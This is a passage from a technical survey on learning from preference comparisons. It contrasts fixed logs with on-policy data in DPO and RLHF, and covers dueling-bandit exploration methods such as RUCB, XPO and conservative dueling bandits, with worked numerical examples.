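A policy's errors do harm only where the policy acts, and comparisons of its own responses provide the most evidence there. On the news site, the learned policy shows chess 42% of the time because of two lucky wins in a log of 100 comparisons. Suppose the site now draws 100 new pairs of articles from this policy and asks visitors which they prefer. Because the policy scores chess too highly, it samples chess often, and about 49 of the pairs set chess against another article. The fitted scores predict that chess will win about 47 of these, but with its true score it wins about 14. Refitting the scores to the new comparisons lowers chess's score, without the site having to search for the error.

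This works much better for overrated options than for underrated ones. If chess had lost its two comparisons and ended with a fitted score of −5, the policy would show it about once in 31,000 articles. It would appear in about one in 15,000 on-policy pairs, compared with one in 50 from the old recommender. If chess were the best article, discovering that would take a very long time. Still, overrating is usually the more harmful error, and on-policy comparisons correct it.

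### Fresh responses without new labels

Part of the advantage comes from new responses alone, without new labels. Song and colleagues show this by comparing DPO with standard RLHF. They assume that both methods learn scores with root-mean-square error e over the reference model's responses. For DPO, these are the scores implied by the policy, β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). The suboptimality of both methods is then at most of order C·e. For DPO, C is the all-policy coefficient, while for RLHF it is the local coefficient, which counts only policies within a KL distance of 2M/β from the reference model, where M is the largest size a fitted score can have.

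DPO provably requires all-policy coverage. If the reference model never produces some response, a policy can fit the scores almost perfectly on the other responses and still have J(π) = −∞.

The proof uses three responses. For example, suppose the reference model gives the first two responses half the time each and never gives the third. Let the true scores of the first two be 0.1 and 0, and let β = 0.1. The best policy then gives them 73.1% and 26.9% of the time. Now suppose DPO's implied scores for both are too low by 0.01, with Z(x) at its true value. Each probability shrinks by a factor of e^(−0.01/0.1), or about 0.905, to 66.2% and 24.3%. Probabilities must add up to one, so the remaining 9.5% goes to the third response. The KL divergence is infinite because the reference model gives that response zero probability.

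More comparisons of the first two responses would not help. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, which is 2.72 for both this policy and the best one, so the two policies have the same loss. An error of 0.1 in both scores would also leave the ratio unchanged, and would give the third response a probability of 63%.

The penalty is infinite because the reference model gives the third response a probability of exactly zero, which a real language model never does. If that probability is one in a million instead, the KL divergence is only about 1.1. But if the third response has a true score of −1, the policy still has a suboptimality of about 0.20 and is worse than the reference model it started from.

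RLHF avoids this problem because its KL penalty is an average over the policy's own responses, estimated by sampling from the policy. A policy that gives the third response 9.5% of the time will soon produce it in training and incur a large penalty. DPO evaluates the log-ratio only for responses in the preference log, which doesn't contain the third response.

This contrast assumes that fitted scores are bounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that without this assumption RLHF would also fail on their example, since a reward model that gives the third response an unlimited score leads the policy to choose it every time. They defend the assumption by pointing out that developers routinely clip or normalise a reward model's output, while DPO's implied score has no natural limit. The size of the bound also matters. In the one-in-a-million version, RLHF gives the third response at most 1.2%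 of the time if no fitted score can exceed 1, but up to 99.6% of the time if the limit is 2.

The local coefficient may therefore be no better than the all-policy one. With M = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL distance 2M/β is 20. On the news site, the policy that always shows chess is only 4.6 away from the reference, so it is within this distance and both coefficients are 100. For language models, both can be extremely large. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 37%, has a probability of about e^(−100). A policy that gives this response 20% of the time is still within a KL distance of 20, although it has multiplied the response's probability by about 10⁴². Song and colleagues recognise that this ratio can grow exponentially, and they assume a reasonably small local coefficient. Their result is best read as showing that RLHF has a guarantee, possibly a weak one, in cases where DPO has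 none.

DPO's problem in the example also depends on the responses having nothing in common. In a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 features, Song and colleagues gave DPO 10,000 comparisons among 50 of the responses. DPO raised the probability of the best response even though it was not among those 50, because what DPO learned about their features also applied to it. When they instead used 500 responses with no shared features, half of them in the log, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen responses, which could be arbitrarily bad. A large language model is probably somewhere between these two cases.

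Without new labels, though, RLHF can't correct the reward model's score for chess. Sampling fresh responses only keeps the policy from drifting towards responses that the KL penalty should rule out. DPO would have the same guarantee if one could discard every policy too far from the reference model. HyPO, which Song and colleagues propose, approximates this by adding a KL penalty computed on unlabelled samples.

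### New labels without special exploration

When the labels are new too, a learner can succeed without deliberately trying uncertain options. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study one such learner in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. In each round, it obtains a preference between a response from its current policy and one from the reference model, refits the scores to all comparisons so far, and adopts the policy that is best under the new scores. The authors call this greedy because it uses the estimated scores as they are, with no bonus for uncertainty.

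With a KL penalty, the regret after T rounds provably grows only like log T. The shortfall in each round is at most about η times the squared error of the scores. That error falls roughly like 1/t, and the sum of 1/t over T rounds is about log T. Without the penalty, no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √T in the worst case. For 10,000 rounds, log T is about 9 and √T is 100. The log T bound also holds for general preferences.

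The KL penalty also makes special exploration unnecessary. If scores lie between 0 and 1, every policy that could be best gives each response between e^(−η) and e^η times its probability under the reference model. The reference model must therefore sometimes produce any response that the best policy uses often. Drawing the second response from the reference model also protects against the underrating problem on the news site, since chess would still make up 1% of those draws.

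The drawback is an extra factor of e^η in the regret bound, which is about 22,000 when β = 0.1. Wu and colleagues tested the method in simulations with six actions and β = 1. Greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than methods with an uncertainty bonus, but regret grew at about the same rate for both. The simulations used a strong penalty, for which the extra factor is small, so they provide little evidence about the weaker penalties common in language models.

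This result alone does not favour on-policy data over a fixed log. Wu and colleagues also prove that greedy learning from a log needs on the order of 1/ε comparisons. Regret of order log T implies an average suboptimality of order (log T)/T, so online learning also needs about 1/ε rounds, up to a logarithmic factor. The case for on-policy data therefore depends on later comparisons being more informative than earlier ones.

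### How each batch improves the next

Kim and colleagues argue for drawing comparisons from the current policy, based on what they call the coverage improvement principle. A batch of comparisons moves the policy closer to the best one. The improved policy's responses are then more representative of the best policy's, so the next batch of the same size reduces the error more than the previous one did.

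They assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that every policy has the form

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(θ·φ(x, y))

where φ(x, y) is a list of d features with length at most 1 and θ is a list of weights. This is called a linear softmax policy. The reference model has θ = 0, the best policy has weights θ*, and R is the largest distance from zero that θ* may have. R therefore limits how far the best policy can be from the reference model. If the scores have a range of order 1, R is about 1/β, and the bounds below assume this. The error ε is the distance between the learned weights and θ*.

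Let C(r) be the worst coverage of the best policy by any policy whose weights are within a distance r of θ*. Coverage measures how much the features vary under one policy compared with the other. C(r) equals 1 when r = 0 and is at most e^(2r), which is 7.4 for r = 1 and 2,981 for r = 4. In the results below, C without an argument means C(R), the coefficient at the start.

The algorithm is on-policy DPO. In each round it samples n pairs from the current policy, obtains labels, and minimises the DPO loss on the new batch alone. The loss always measures the policy's change from the original reference model. If the error before a round is r, the squared error afterwards is at most of order

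R² C(r)/n

leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the features. As an illustration, let R = 4, let C(r) grow smoothly from 1 at r = 0 to 1,000 at r = 4 (as 1000^(r/4)), and use 4,000 comparisons per round.

| Round | Error before | Coverage coefficient | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 32 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 1.8 | 0.09 |

The first round only halves the error, but it reduces the coverage coefficient by a factor of about 30, and the second round reduces the error much more with the same number of labels. If all 12,000 comparisons came from the reference model, the coefficient would stay at 1,000 and the same formula would give an error of about 1.2.

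That calculation uses an upper bound for both kinds of data, so it doesn't prove that a fixed log must do worse. Kim and colleagues prove this separately with a lower bound. In the worst case, any method that learns from a log sampled from the reference model needs at least on the order of C/ε² comparisons. In one of their constructions, a single common response takes up nearly the entire log, and many rare ones share the rest. The best policy uses all of them about equally. If the rare responses together make up 0.1% of the log, about 99.8% of pairs contain only the common response and give no information about how the rare ones rank. Pessimism or a better loss can't recover information that the log lacks. A log from some other source has its own coefficient, which may be much smaller.

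On-policy DPO needs of order

max(R²/ε², C log(R/ε))

comparisons in total. The second term is the cost of reaching a policy with good coverage, and the first is the cost of precise estimation once coverage is good. For C = 1,000, R = 4 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the fixed log needs about 100,000 comparisons and on-policy DPO about 3,700. (The illustration above used 12,000, mainly because halving the error in the first round takes a batch of 4C.) The difference depends strongly on the target:

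| Target error ε | Fixed log, C/ε² | On-policy DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| 0.5 | 4,000 | 2,100 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 3,700 |
| 0.01 | 10,000,000 | 160,000 |

For a rough target, the two are about equal. Kim and colleagues describe the difference as exponential, because the factor multiplying C is 1/ε² for a log but only log(R/ε) for on-policy data. The total saving is more limited, because for small ε the first term dominates and the ratio between the two columns stays at C/R², or about 63 in this example. On-policy data therefore helps most when the reference model covers the best policy poorly and the target is strict.

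These figures show how the requirements grow and are not forecasts. The proven batch size includes a factor of at least 2,800 d², so with ten features and C = 1,000 the theorem requires hundreds of millions of comparisons per round. The lower bound for fixed logs has no comparably large factor. Taken literally, the two theorems establish an advantage for on-policy comparisons only when C is very large, although the batch sizes in such proofs are usually larger than a method needs.

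If coverage improves quickly enough as the policy approaches the best one, the middle rounds can use smaller batches. The total number of comparisons is then of the same order as one large batch at the start and another at the end. So someone with a fixed labelling budget would use most of it early, when coverage is poor, and late, when the aim is precision.

### When only the top response matters

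The bounds from Wu and colleagues and from Kim and colleagues look different partly because the two groups measure error differently. The KL divergence from the best policy grows with the square of the distance between the weights, so if reaching a distance of ε takes C/ε² comparisons, reaching a suboptimality of ε takes C/ε. This agrees with the 1/ε in Wu and colleagues' bound.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* considers a system that always gives its top-ranked response. A fixed log does much better in this setting. If the best response leads every other by a clear margin under every set of scores the learner considers possible, learning from a fixed log needs only on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons. Once the estimates rank the right response first, further precision makes no difference. On-policy learning has a similar guarantee but with worse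 constants, because the proof treats on-policy responses as a distorted sample from the reference model.

The paper supports this with simulated logs of up to 1,000 comparisons among six responses. An exponential curve fitted the decline in error better than a curve proportional to 1/n, with an R² of 0.88 against 0.66 on a logarithmic scale. The conditions were favourable, however. The reference model sampled uniformly from the six responses, so coverage was good, and the author tried 47 randomly generated problems before finding one with a wide enough margin. If the best response were rare in the log, the error would still fall exponentially, but perhaps too slowly to matter in practice.

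### Tests on summaries and chat

Kim and colleagues tested on-policy DPO on two language tasks, using a reward model to label the pairs in both. The first task was summarising Reddit posts with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. In each of five rounds, the current policy wrote two summaries of every post, a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model picked the better one, and DPO trained on the new pairs with β = 0.1. The comparison run made five passes over the pairs from the first round. GPT-5 mini judged the summaries from both methods against the starting model's. Averaged over five runs, on-policy DPO made large gains, while DPO on fixed data levelled off early and got worse after the first pass.

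The comparison is well controlled in that both runs started from the same batch, but on-policy DPO received five times as many labelled pairs. Comparing it with a run on an equally large log from the starting model would have shown how much of the gain came from where the responses were sampled and how much came from having more of them.

The second task was general chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using prompts from UltraFeedback and another 8-billion-parameter reward model. Kim and colleagues also tested reward distillation, which trains the policy on the difference between two responses' scores instead of on which response won. This removes the randomness of individual judgements, so in theory the error falls like 1/n instead of 1/√n, until it reaches the reward model's own error. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. The starting model scored 32.0%.

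| Method | Fixed data | On-policy, round 1 | On-policy, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3% | 39.8% | 45.4% |
| Preference distillation | 36.5% | 37.9% | 44.0% |
| REBEL | 33.9% | 40.8% | 42.9% |
| REBEL with calibrated rewards | not tested | 39.0% | 44.1% |

The two REBEL methods ran for five rounds or passes and the others for three. Wherever both versions exist, the on-policy one scored 4 to 9 points higher. The fixed-data and on-policy DPO models scored within two points of each other on all six tests of general ability, such as mathematics and science questions, so the gains in chat came with little loss elsewhere.

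Stale data may not explain the entire gap, because repeated training on the same comparisons probably also does harm. REBEL reached 40.8% after one on-policy round but 33.9% after five passes over fixed data, even though both used responses from the starting model. The summarisation results also suggest that repeated training is harmful.

Fresh samples did not guarantee steady progress either. REBEL reached 43.8% in its third round and then declined. It measures each change from the previous policy instead of the original reference model, so its shifts towards high-scoring responses accumulate. If an advantage doubles a response's odds in each round, those odds are 32 times as high after five rounds, and in the long run the policy always gives the same response. Kim and colleagues predicted this decline, and their calibrated version, which subtracts what the policy learned in earlier rounds,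 had its best result in the last round.

### What the argument requires

The size of the first batch must still be of order C, because that batch comes from the reference model and so has the same coverage as a fixed log. In the illustration above, batches of 1,000 instead of 4,000 would leave the error bound at 4 after every round. Kim and colleagues cite earlier proofs that any learner starting from the reference model, online or offline, may need about C samples before it can learn much. If the best response appears once in 10,000 samples, the learner needs about 5,000 pairs to get one example of it. Kim and colleagues can remove the dependence on C only by mixing in comparisons chosen in advance to be informative.

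The labels also have to be correct. Kim and colleagues assume that the judge's preferences follow the true scores, apart from the usual Bradley-Terry randomness. If the judge has a consistent bias, on-policy learning converges to the judge's preferences. Suppose a judge adds half a point to long answers. With β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of long answers by about 148 in the policy that is optimal under the judge's scores, and more comparisons from the same judge only fit the learner more closely to the wrong scores. This matters because frequent relabelling usually relies on AI judges or reward models, as it did in these experiments. A fixed log of careful human judgements could be the better source if the only fresh labels available are much worse.

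The main proof covers linear softmax policies with fixed features and assumes that the best policy is one of them. Under those conditions, the DPO loss has a single minimum and an error in θ directly reduces coverage. In a neural network, training changes the features, so an update that improves the policy on one kind of prompt can make it worse on another. Kim and colleagues extend the analysis of reward distillation to more general policies, but they have to assume that coverage improves steadily as the policy approaches the best one. The steady gains in their chat experiments are consistent with that assumption, though they did not measure the coverage coefficient there.

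## The case for choosing comparisons deliberately

On-policy comparisons quickly expose options that a policy overrates, but they seldom include options that it underrates. They also use labels on pairs whose outcome the learner could already predict. A learner that chooses its own comparisons can reduce both problems, although it will sometimes show people poor options. The theory of how to choose began with search engines, where comparisons were almost free to collect but showing poor results annoyed users.

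### From click logs to duels

Most early work on learning from a search engine's users relied on logs of their clicks. In *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue and Joachims (2009) object that such logs are biased, because the learner has no control over which results the users saw. Users also tend to click on higher-ranked results regardless of relevance. Yue and Joachims instead build on interleaving, which merges the results of two ranking methods into one list and uses the clicks to infer which method the user prefers.

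Interleaving can need far less data than an A/B test, which shows each user the results of only one method. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) reports a speedup of about 50 times. In 29 cases where Airbnb ran both, the two agreed on the direction of the effect 82% of the time. They can disagree when a ranking method optimises the results as a set, probably because merging two lists breaks up both sets. In one such case, interleaving showed significant harm while the A/B test found no effect.

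Asking each user to compare any two methods gives this saving. Choosing the two methods well can save more, and Yue and Joachims formalized that choice as the dueling bandit problem. Their algorithm keeps a current ranking method, described by d numbers, and compares it with a slightly altered copy. If the copy wins, the algorithm moves the current method a small step towards it. Regret grows at most like T^(3/4) over T comparisons, so the average regret per comparison shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/4), and halving it can take 16 times as many comparisons.

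### What counts as the best option

With K ready-made options instead of a continuous range, the natural target is the Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one more than half the time. Dueling regret is this winner's average advantage over the two options shown. Yue, Broder and colleagues, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, call this measure strong regret, though they use the sum instead of the average. They also define weak regret, which counts only the better of the two options. If a news site with true scores of 0 for football, 1 for politics and 2 for science shows science against football, the dueling regret is about 0.19 and the weak regret is zero. Weak regret suits a site whose visitors can ignore the worse article.

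A Condorcet winner may not exist. Suppose a politics article beats a football article 60% of the time, football beats science 70% of the time, and science beats politics 80% of the time. Every article loses to another one. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) proposes a target that always exists, the von Neumann winner, which is a random mixture of options that wins at least half the time against any single option. In the example, the mixture shows football 50% of the time, politics 33% and science 17%, and it wins exactly half its duels with each article. Science gets the smallest share even though its 80% win rate against politics is the highest of the three.

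The proof that such a mixture exists treats the choice as a game between two players who each pick an option and receive +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The game is symmetric, so von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees each player a strategy that at least breaks even on average. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only von Neumann winner.

Researchers differ on how much this matters. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, examined subsets of 64 ways of ranking documents. For every subset size, more than 97% of the subsets had a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others, although larger subsets rarely had a consistent ranking from best to worst. A cycle among the other options does no harm when there is such a winner. Dudík and colleagues expect more trouble with large sets of policies, and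 note that a population can have cyclic preferences even if no individual does.

### Relative Upper Confidence Bound, step by step

The algorithm from Zoghi and colleagues, known as RUCB, needs only a Condorcet winner. For each ordered pair of options it keeps an optimistic estimate of the chance that i beats j:

u(i, j) = (wins of i over j) / N + √(a ln t / N)

Here N is the number of times the two have met, t is the current round, and a is a constant above ½. A pair that has never met gets a high value by convention, and u(i, i) is always ½. Each round has three steps:

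1. Pick a champion at random from the options whose optimistic estimate is at least ½ against every other option.
2. Pick as challenger the option with the highest optimistic estimate against the champion. The champion itself is a candidate, with a value of ½.
3. Compare the two and record the winner.

Suppose the news site runs RUCB on football, politics and science with a = 0.51, the value Zoghi and colleagues used. Round 1 compares an arbitrary pair, say football and politics, and politics wins. In round 2, football's estimate against politics is 0 + √(0.51 ln 2), or about 0.59, so a single loss does not rule football out. If politics is the next champion, the challenger is science, because science and politics have never been compared.

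Now suppose that each pair has met 20 times after 60 rounds.

| Pair | Wins | Optimistic estimate for the first | Optimistic estimate for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, politics | 15–5 | 1.07 | 0.57 |
| Science, football | 17–3 | 1.17 | 0.47 |
| Politics, football | 14–6 | 1.02 | 0.62 |

Football cannot be champion, because its estimate against science is below ½. Politics is the best challenger to science, at 0.57, and science is the best challenger to politics, at 1.07, so round 61 compares these two whichever is champion. They are the only pair that could still change the result.

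If politics wins these comparisons at its true rate of 27%, its estimate against science falls below ½ after roughly 23 more rounds. Science is then the only possible champion, and it is also its own challenger because no other option has an estimate of ½ or more against it. Comparing science with itself adds no regret. But the term ln t keeps growing, so the estimate for politics eventually rises above ½ again, which leads to another comparison. Science and politics are compared about 88 times by round 10,000 and about 132 times by round one million. The number of comparisons with a losing option therefore grows only like log T, and so does regret.

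Zoghi and colleagues tested RUCB on simulated duels between document rankers, in sets of up to 64. The main baseline, Condorcet SAVAGE, compares random pairs and drops an option once it has clearly lost. RUCB ended with 5 to 10 times less regret and reached higher accuracy in about a fifth of the time. Condorcet SAVAGE also adapts to its results, so RUCB's advantage over a log of random pairs would probably have been larger.

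### How fast regret grows

For K options with a Condorcet winner, *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015) cites a proof that RUCB's regret is of order K log T and a lower bound of the same order, so no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The constant depends on how evenly matched the options are. The regret bound that Yue and colleagues prove for their own algorithm is proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the best option's chance of beating the runner-up, minus one half. If science beat politics only 51% of the time, the bound would be 23 times larger than it is at 73%.

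Their algorithm, Interleaved Filter, explores well by comparing some options far more often than others. It compares one candidate with all the remaining options in turn, drops those that clearly lose, and replaces the candidate when another option clearly beats it. With K options, on average about log K of them take part in about K comparisons each, while the rest take part in only about log K. A log that compared all options equally often would use most of its labels on options that a few comparisons can rule out.

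With contexts, each policy can be treated as an option, and the goal is to find the best policy in a given set Π. Dudík and colleagues run two copies of a bandit algorithm against each other. Each copy picks an article for the current visitor, and the copy whose article wins receives +1 while the other receives −1. Regret is of order √(KT ln|Π|), even if an adversary chooses the visitors and their preferences. Going from a thousand policies to a million raises the regret by only about 40%, but the algorithm has to keep a weight for every policy, which is impossible for very large sets.

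Another approach assumes that hidden scores are linear in d known features. *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (2022) gives an algorithm with regret of order √(dT) log T and proves a lower bound that matches up to logarithmic factors, even for weak regret. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2024) has a bound of order d√T. Its algorithm randomly draws a score function that fits the data, favoring those that predict high scores, and acts as if the draw were correct. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm did significantly better than several methods based on confidence bounds, a reminder that the method with the smaller bound is not always better in practice.

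| Problem | Main assumption | Regret, ignoring logarithmic factors in the last two rows |
|---|---|---|
| K options | Condorcet winner | K log T |
| Continuous range of options | Concave hidden score | T^(3/4) |
| Contexts, policies in Π | None about preferences | √(KT ln\|Π\|) |
| Contexts, linear scores | Known features | √(dT) or d√T |

Dudík and colleagues also analyse a simpler plan, which compares random pairs for a while, computes a good policy and then uses it unchanged. Its regret grows like T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. They still recommend considering the simpler plan, because many companies lack the infrastructure to update their exploration after every batch of feedback. The random pairs amount to a fixed log designed to have good coverage.

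### When ordinary sampling misses the best response

A language model can produce far too many responses to compare them all, so learners usually compare samples from the model. Suppose the reference model gives the best response to a prompt once in a million samples. About one pair of samples in 500,000 includes it, so there is a 98% chance that it never appears in 10,000 comparisons on that prompt. If it never appears and shares no features with other responses, the learner gets no evidence about its score, and on-policy training has no signal for raising its probability.

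How much this matters depends on the strength of the KL penalty. Say the reference model gives the rare response one time in a million, and that response scores 1 while all others score 0. With β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the response's odds by about 22,000 but still gives it only 2.2% of the time. The reference model's suboptimality is about 0.002, so missing the response makes little difference. With β = 0.05, the best policy gives the response 99.8% of the time, and the reference model's suboptimality rises to 0.31. The change comes at about β = 0.07, where the gain in score equals the penalty for always giving the rare response. Deliberate exploration is therefore most useful when the penalty is weak, and greedy sampling can work without it when the penalty is strong.

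### Optimism as a change to the loss

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, or XPO, build exploration into on-policy DPO by adding one term to its loss. In each round the learner draws one response from the current policy and another from the reference model, and obtains a label. It then looks for the policy that minimises

(sum of the DPO losses) + α × (sum of log π(y' | x))

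where the second sum runs over the responses y' that came from the reference model, and α sets the strength of exploration. The new term lowers the probability of responses that the reference model often gives, which leaves more for everything else.

This is a form of optimism. Recall that the scores implied by a policy are r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x), and that the highest value of J under those scores is the average of β log Z(x). Averaging the scores over the reference model's responses and rearranging gives

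(highest J) − (average score of the reference model) = β KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The right-hand side grows when π gives less probability to the reference model's usual responses. The extra term therefore favours scores under which a large improvement on the reference model is possible. The DPO losses keep these scores consistent with the labels collected so far, so the scores stop predicting an improvement once comparisons contradict it.

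Suppose a reference model gives response A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time. Only about one in 50 pairs of samples contains both, and comparing A with itself has no effect on the DPO loss. The extra term shifts probability from A to B, so the next round will probably compare the two. If B is worse, it starts losing these comparisons, and the DPO loss pushes its probability back down.

With only two responses, any probability taken from A must go to B, but in a language model it could go to a vast number of other responses, most of them nonsense. The number of comparisons that XPO's guarantee requires depends on a coverage coefficient, which measures how well the best possible log could cover every policy the learner considers. If the learner considers all policies over K unrelated responses, the coefficient is K. XPO therefore relies on a restricted set of policies, or on features that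 responses share, to direct its exploration.

Value-incentivized preference optimization, from Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), applies the same idea to the reward model. It fits scores by maximum likelihood but adds a bonus proportional to the highest value of J under those scores. For a fixed log, the bonus becomes a penalty, which makes the method pessimistic. As in the pessimistic methods, a baseline policy serves as a reference point for the scores. Optimism explores by lowering the probability of the baseline's responses, while pessimism uses a log cautiously by raising it.

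### Choosing pairs by uncertainty

Optimism changes the policy that produces the responses. A learner can also keep its policy and choose which of the available responses to compare. With linear scores, it can measure how much it would learn from a comparison using a matrix V. This is the matrix Σ from Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method, but with a sum over past comparisons instead of an average. If the features of the two responses in a new comparison differ by z, the learner's uncertainty about that comparison is proportional to √(zᵀV⁻¹z).

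Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Online Clustering of Dueling Bandits*, use a rule with two parts. The first response y₁ is the one with the highest estimated score. The second maximises

θ̂·φ(x, y) + b √[(φ(x, y) − φ(x, y₁))ᵀ V⁻¹ (φ(x, y) − φ(x, y₁))]

where b sets the weight on uncertainty. For example, let V have 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that past comparisons have tested the first feature far more than the second, and let b = 2. One candidate scores an estimated 0.05 below y₁ and differs from it by 0.5 in the first feature. Its uncertainty bonus is 0.1, for a net advantage of 0.05 over y₁. Another scores an estimated 0.3 below y₁ and differs by 0.5 in the second feature. Its bonus is 0.5, for a net advantage of 0.2, so the learner picks it despite its lower estimate.

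Wang and colleagues further reduce the number of labels needed by sharing labels between users. Their algorithm starts by treating all users as one group and separates those whose estimated preferences differ. They prove that regret falls as the groups get larger, assuming that users in the same group have identical preferences.

A large neural network has no fixed features from which to compute V. Asghari and colleagues therefore estimate uncertainty from the disagreement among a hundred reward models. This works for any network, but if all the models make the same mistake, a pair that would expose it looks uninformative.

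### A sampling plan fixed before training

The methods so far choose each comparison based on earlier answers. Kim and colleagues show that a plan fixed before training can provide much of the benefit. They adapt G-optimal design, a classical method for planning experiments, which chooses how often to test each option to minimize the largest uncertainty about any option.

Suppose that preferences depend only on formality, a feature that runs from 0 to 1. The reference model's responses cluster around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so their variance is 0.0025. For a response at either extreme, the squared distance from the mean divided by the variance is 0.5²/0.0025 = 100. Sampling half the responses at 0 and half at 1 raises the variance to 0.25 and lowers the ratio to 1. Ignoring the effect of the logistic curve, this design needs about a hundredth as many comparisons to rank extreme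 responses with the same precision.

For d features, a theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz guarantees a design whose largest ratio is d. Comparisons show only differences between responses to the same prompt, so Kim and colleagues build their design in two steps. For each prompt, they find the mix of responses that minimizes the largest ratio, measuring features relative to that mix's average. They then choose how often to use each prompt, since prompts may differ in which features they test. The resulting preferential G-optimal design has a largest ratio of at most d².

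Training then takes two rounds of DPO. In each round, half the comparisons come from the design and half from the current policy. The design half of the first round makes the estimates reasonably accurate for every response, including those the reference model rarely gives, so the resulting policy covers the best policy well. The on-policy half of the second round then makes the estimates precise for the responses the best policy tends to give. Each round needs on the order of dR²/ε² comparisons, where R bounds the distance between the weights of the best policy and the reference model, and this number does not depend on the coverage coefficient C.

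Let d = 10, R = 7, ε = 0.1 and C = 1,000,000. Ignoring constants, the two-round formula gives 49,000 comparisons per round, or 98,000 in total. The formulas for on-policy DPO and for a log from the reference model give about 4.2 million and 100 million. The comparison is rough because those two formulas leave out factors that depend on the features. The two-round guarantee also uses a different measure of error, which gives more weight to directions in which the best policy's responses vary. Still, the two-round figure would stay the same if C were larger, while the other two would grow in proportion to C.

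The obstacles are practical. The method requires computing a design for every prompt, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether this is avoidable. It also assumes that someone can supply the responses in the design. If the design includes an extremely formal answer that the model never gives, a person has to write it or find it through a search. The paper's experiments cover on-policy DPO and reward distillation, so how well the design works on a real language model is an open question.

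### Can anyone compute the optimistic choice?

Kim and colleagues object that many exploration methods require optimising complex and often impractical objectives. This is a fair criticism of methods that search a confidence set for the most favourable scores, which face the same difficulty with large networks as pessimism does. It is less convincing against XPO, whose extra term takes little computation. XPO's guarantee is hard to obtain, however, because the proof assumes that training finds the policy with the lowest loss, and training a neural network may not. XPO also requires choosing α. A small value has little effect, while a large one pushes the policy away from good responses faster than labels can correct it.

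### Protecting users during exploration

Exploration can also harm the people who make the comparisons. The most uncertain pair may consist of two poor options, and a visitor who keeps seeing such pairs may leave. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, address this with a constraint based on a trusted policy already in use, which they call the baseline. Each option's score s is its probability of beating the best available option, so the best option has a score of ½. At every round t, the learner must satisfy

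sum of max(s(y₁), s(y₂)) ≥ (1 − α) × (sum of the baseline's scores)

where both sums run over all rounds up to t, and α is now the shortfall that the operator will tolerate.

On the news site, science has a score of 0.50, politics 0.27 and football 0.12. Suppose the baseline always shows politics, and α = 0.05. A pair whose better article is football falls short of the requirement by about 0.136. Any pair that includes politics exceeds it by at least 0.013, so about ten such pairs make up for one that falls short. A pair that includes science exceeds it by about 0.245, enough to make up for almost two.

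The algorithm for linear scores keeps a running lower bound on this surplus. Each round it proposes the most uncertain pair among the options that could still be best, and shows the pair only if the surplus is certain to stay at zero or above. Otherwise it falls back on the baseline, which Deb and colleagues pair with the promising option that differs from it most in untested directions. Pairing the baseline with itself would also be safe, but the answer would be a coin flip with no information. The constraint counts only the better option in a pair, so any partner for the baseline is safe. The comparison keeps at least half the uncertainty of the rejected pair, so the algorithm still learns when it falls back on the baseline.

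Regret is of order d√T, the same as without the constraint, plus a term that does not grow with T. This term is proportional to 1/α², so halving the tolerated shortfall α can make it four times larger.

Deb and colleagues tested the method in 50 simulations of 10,000 rounds, with 50 options per round and α = 0.05. They measured the ratio of the learner's cumulative score to the baseline's, which should be at least 0.95. For the unconstrained algorithm, the average ratio fell to 0.839 and stayed below 0.95 for about the first 100 rounds. For the constrained algorithm, it never fell below 0.991, but regret was 39% higher than for the unconstrained one. Always using the baseline gave 3.5 times the regret of the constrained algorithm. In a second set of simulations, with nonlinear scores and α = 0.02, the constraint raised regret more, to 2.69 times that of the unconstrained algorithm.

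These results suggest that much of the harm from exploration comes early and can be avoided with a moderate trade-off. But the data are artificial, and the ratios are averages over the simulations, so a single run could have done worse. Deb and colleagues also tuned the confidence margins to smaller values than their proof allows. The constraint still permits some bad experiences. A visitor can see one terrible article as long as the other is good, and a learner that has exceeded the requirement in earlier rounds can show two poor ones. The operator also has to know the baseline's scores, or at least bounds on them.

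### What the base model can produce

The most serious limit on exploration is that a learner can compare only responses it can obtain. On-policy learning and fixed logs both need about C samples from the reference model. Kim and colleagues cite two proofs of this requirement, one from the XPO paper and one from *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025). Both proofs use a problem with two options, in which the reference model is unlikely to sample the better one even once. C can grow exponentially with 1/β.

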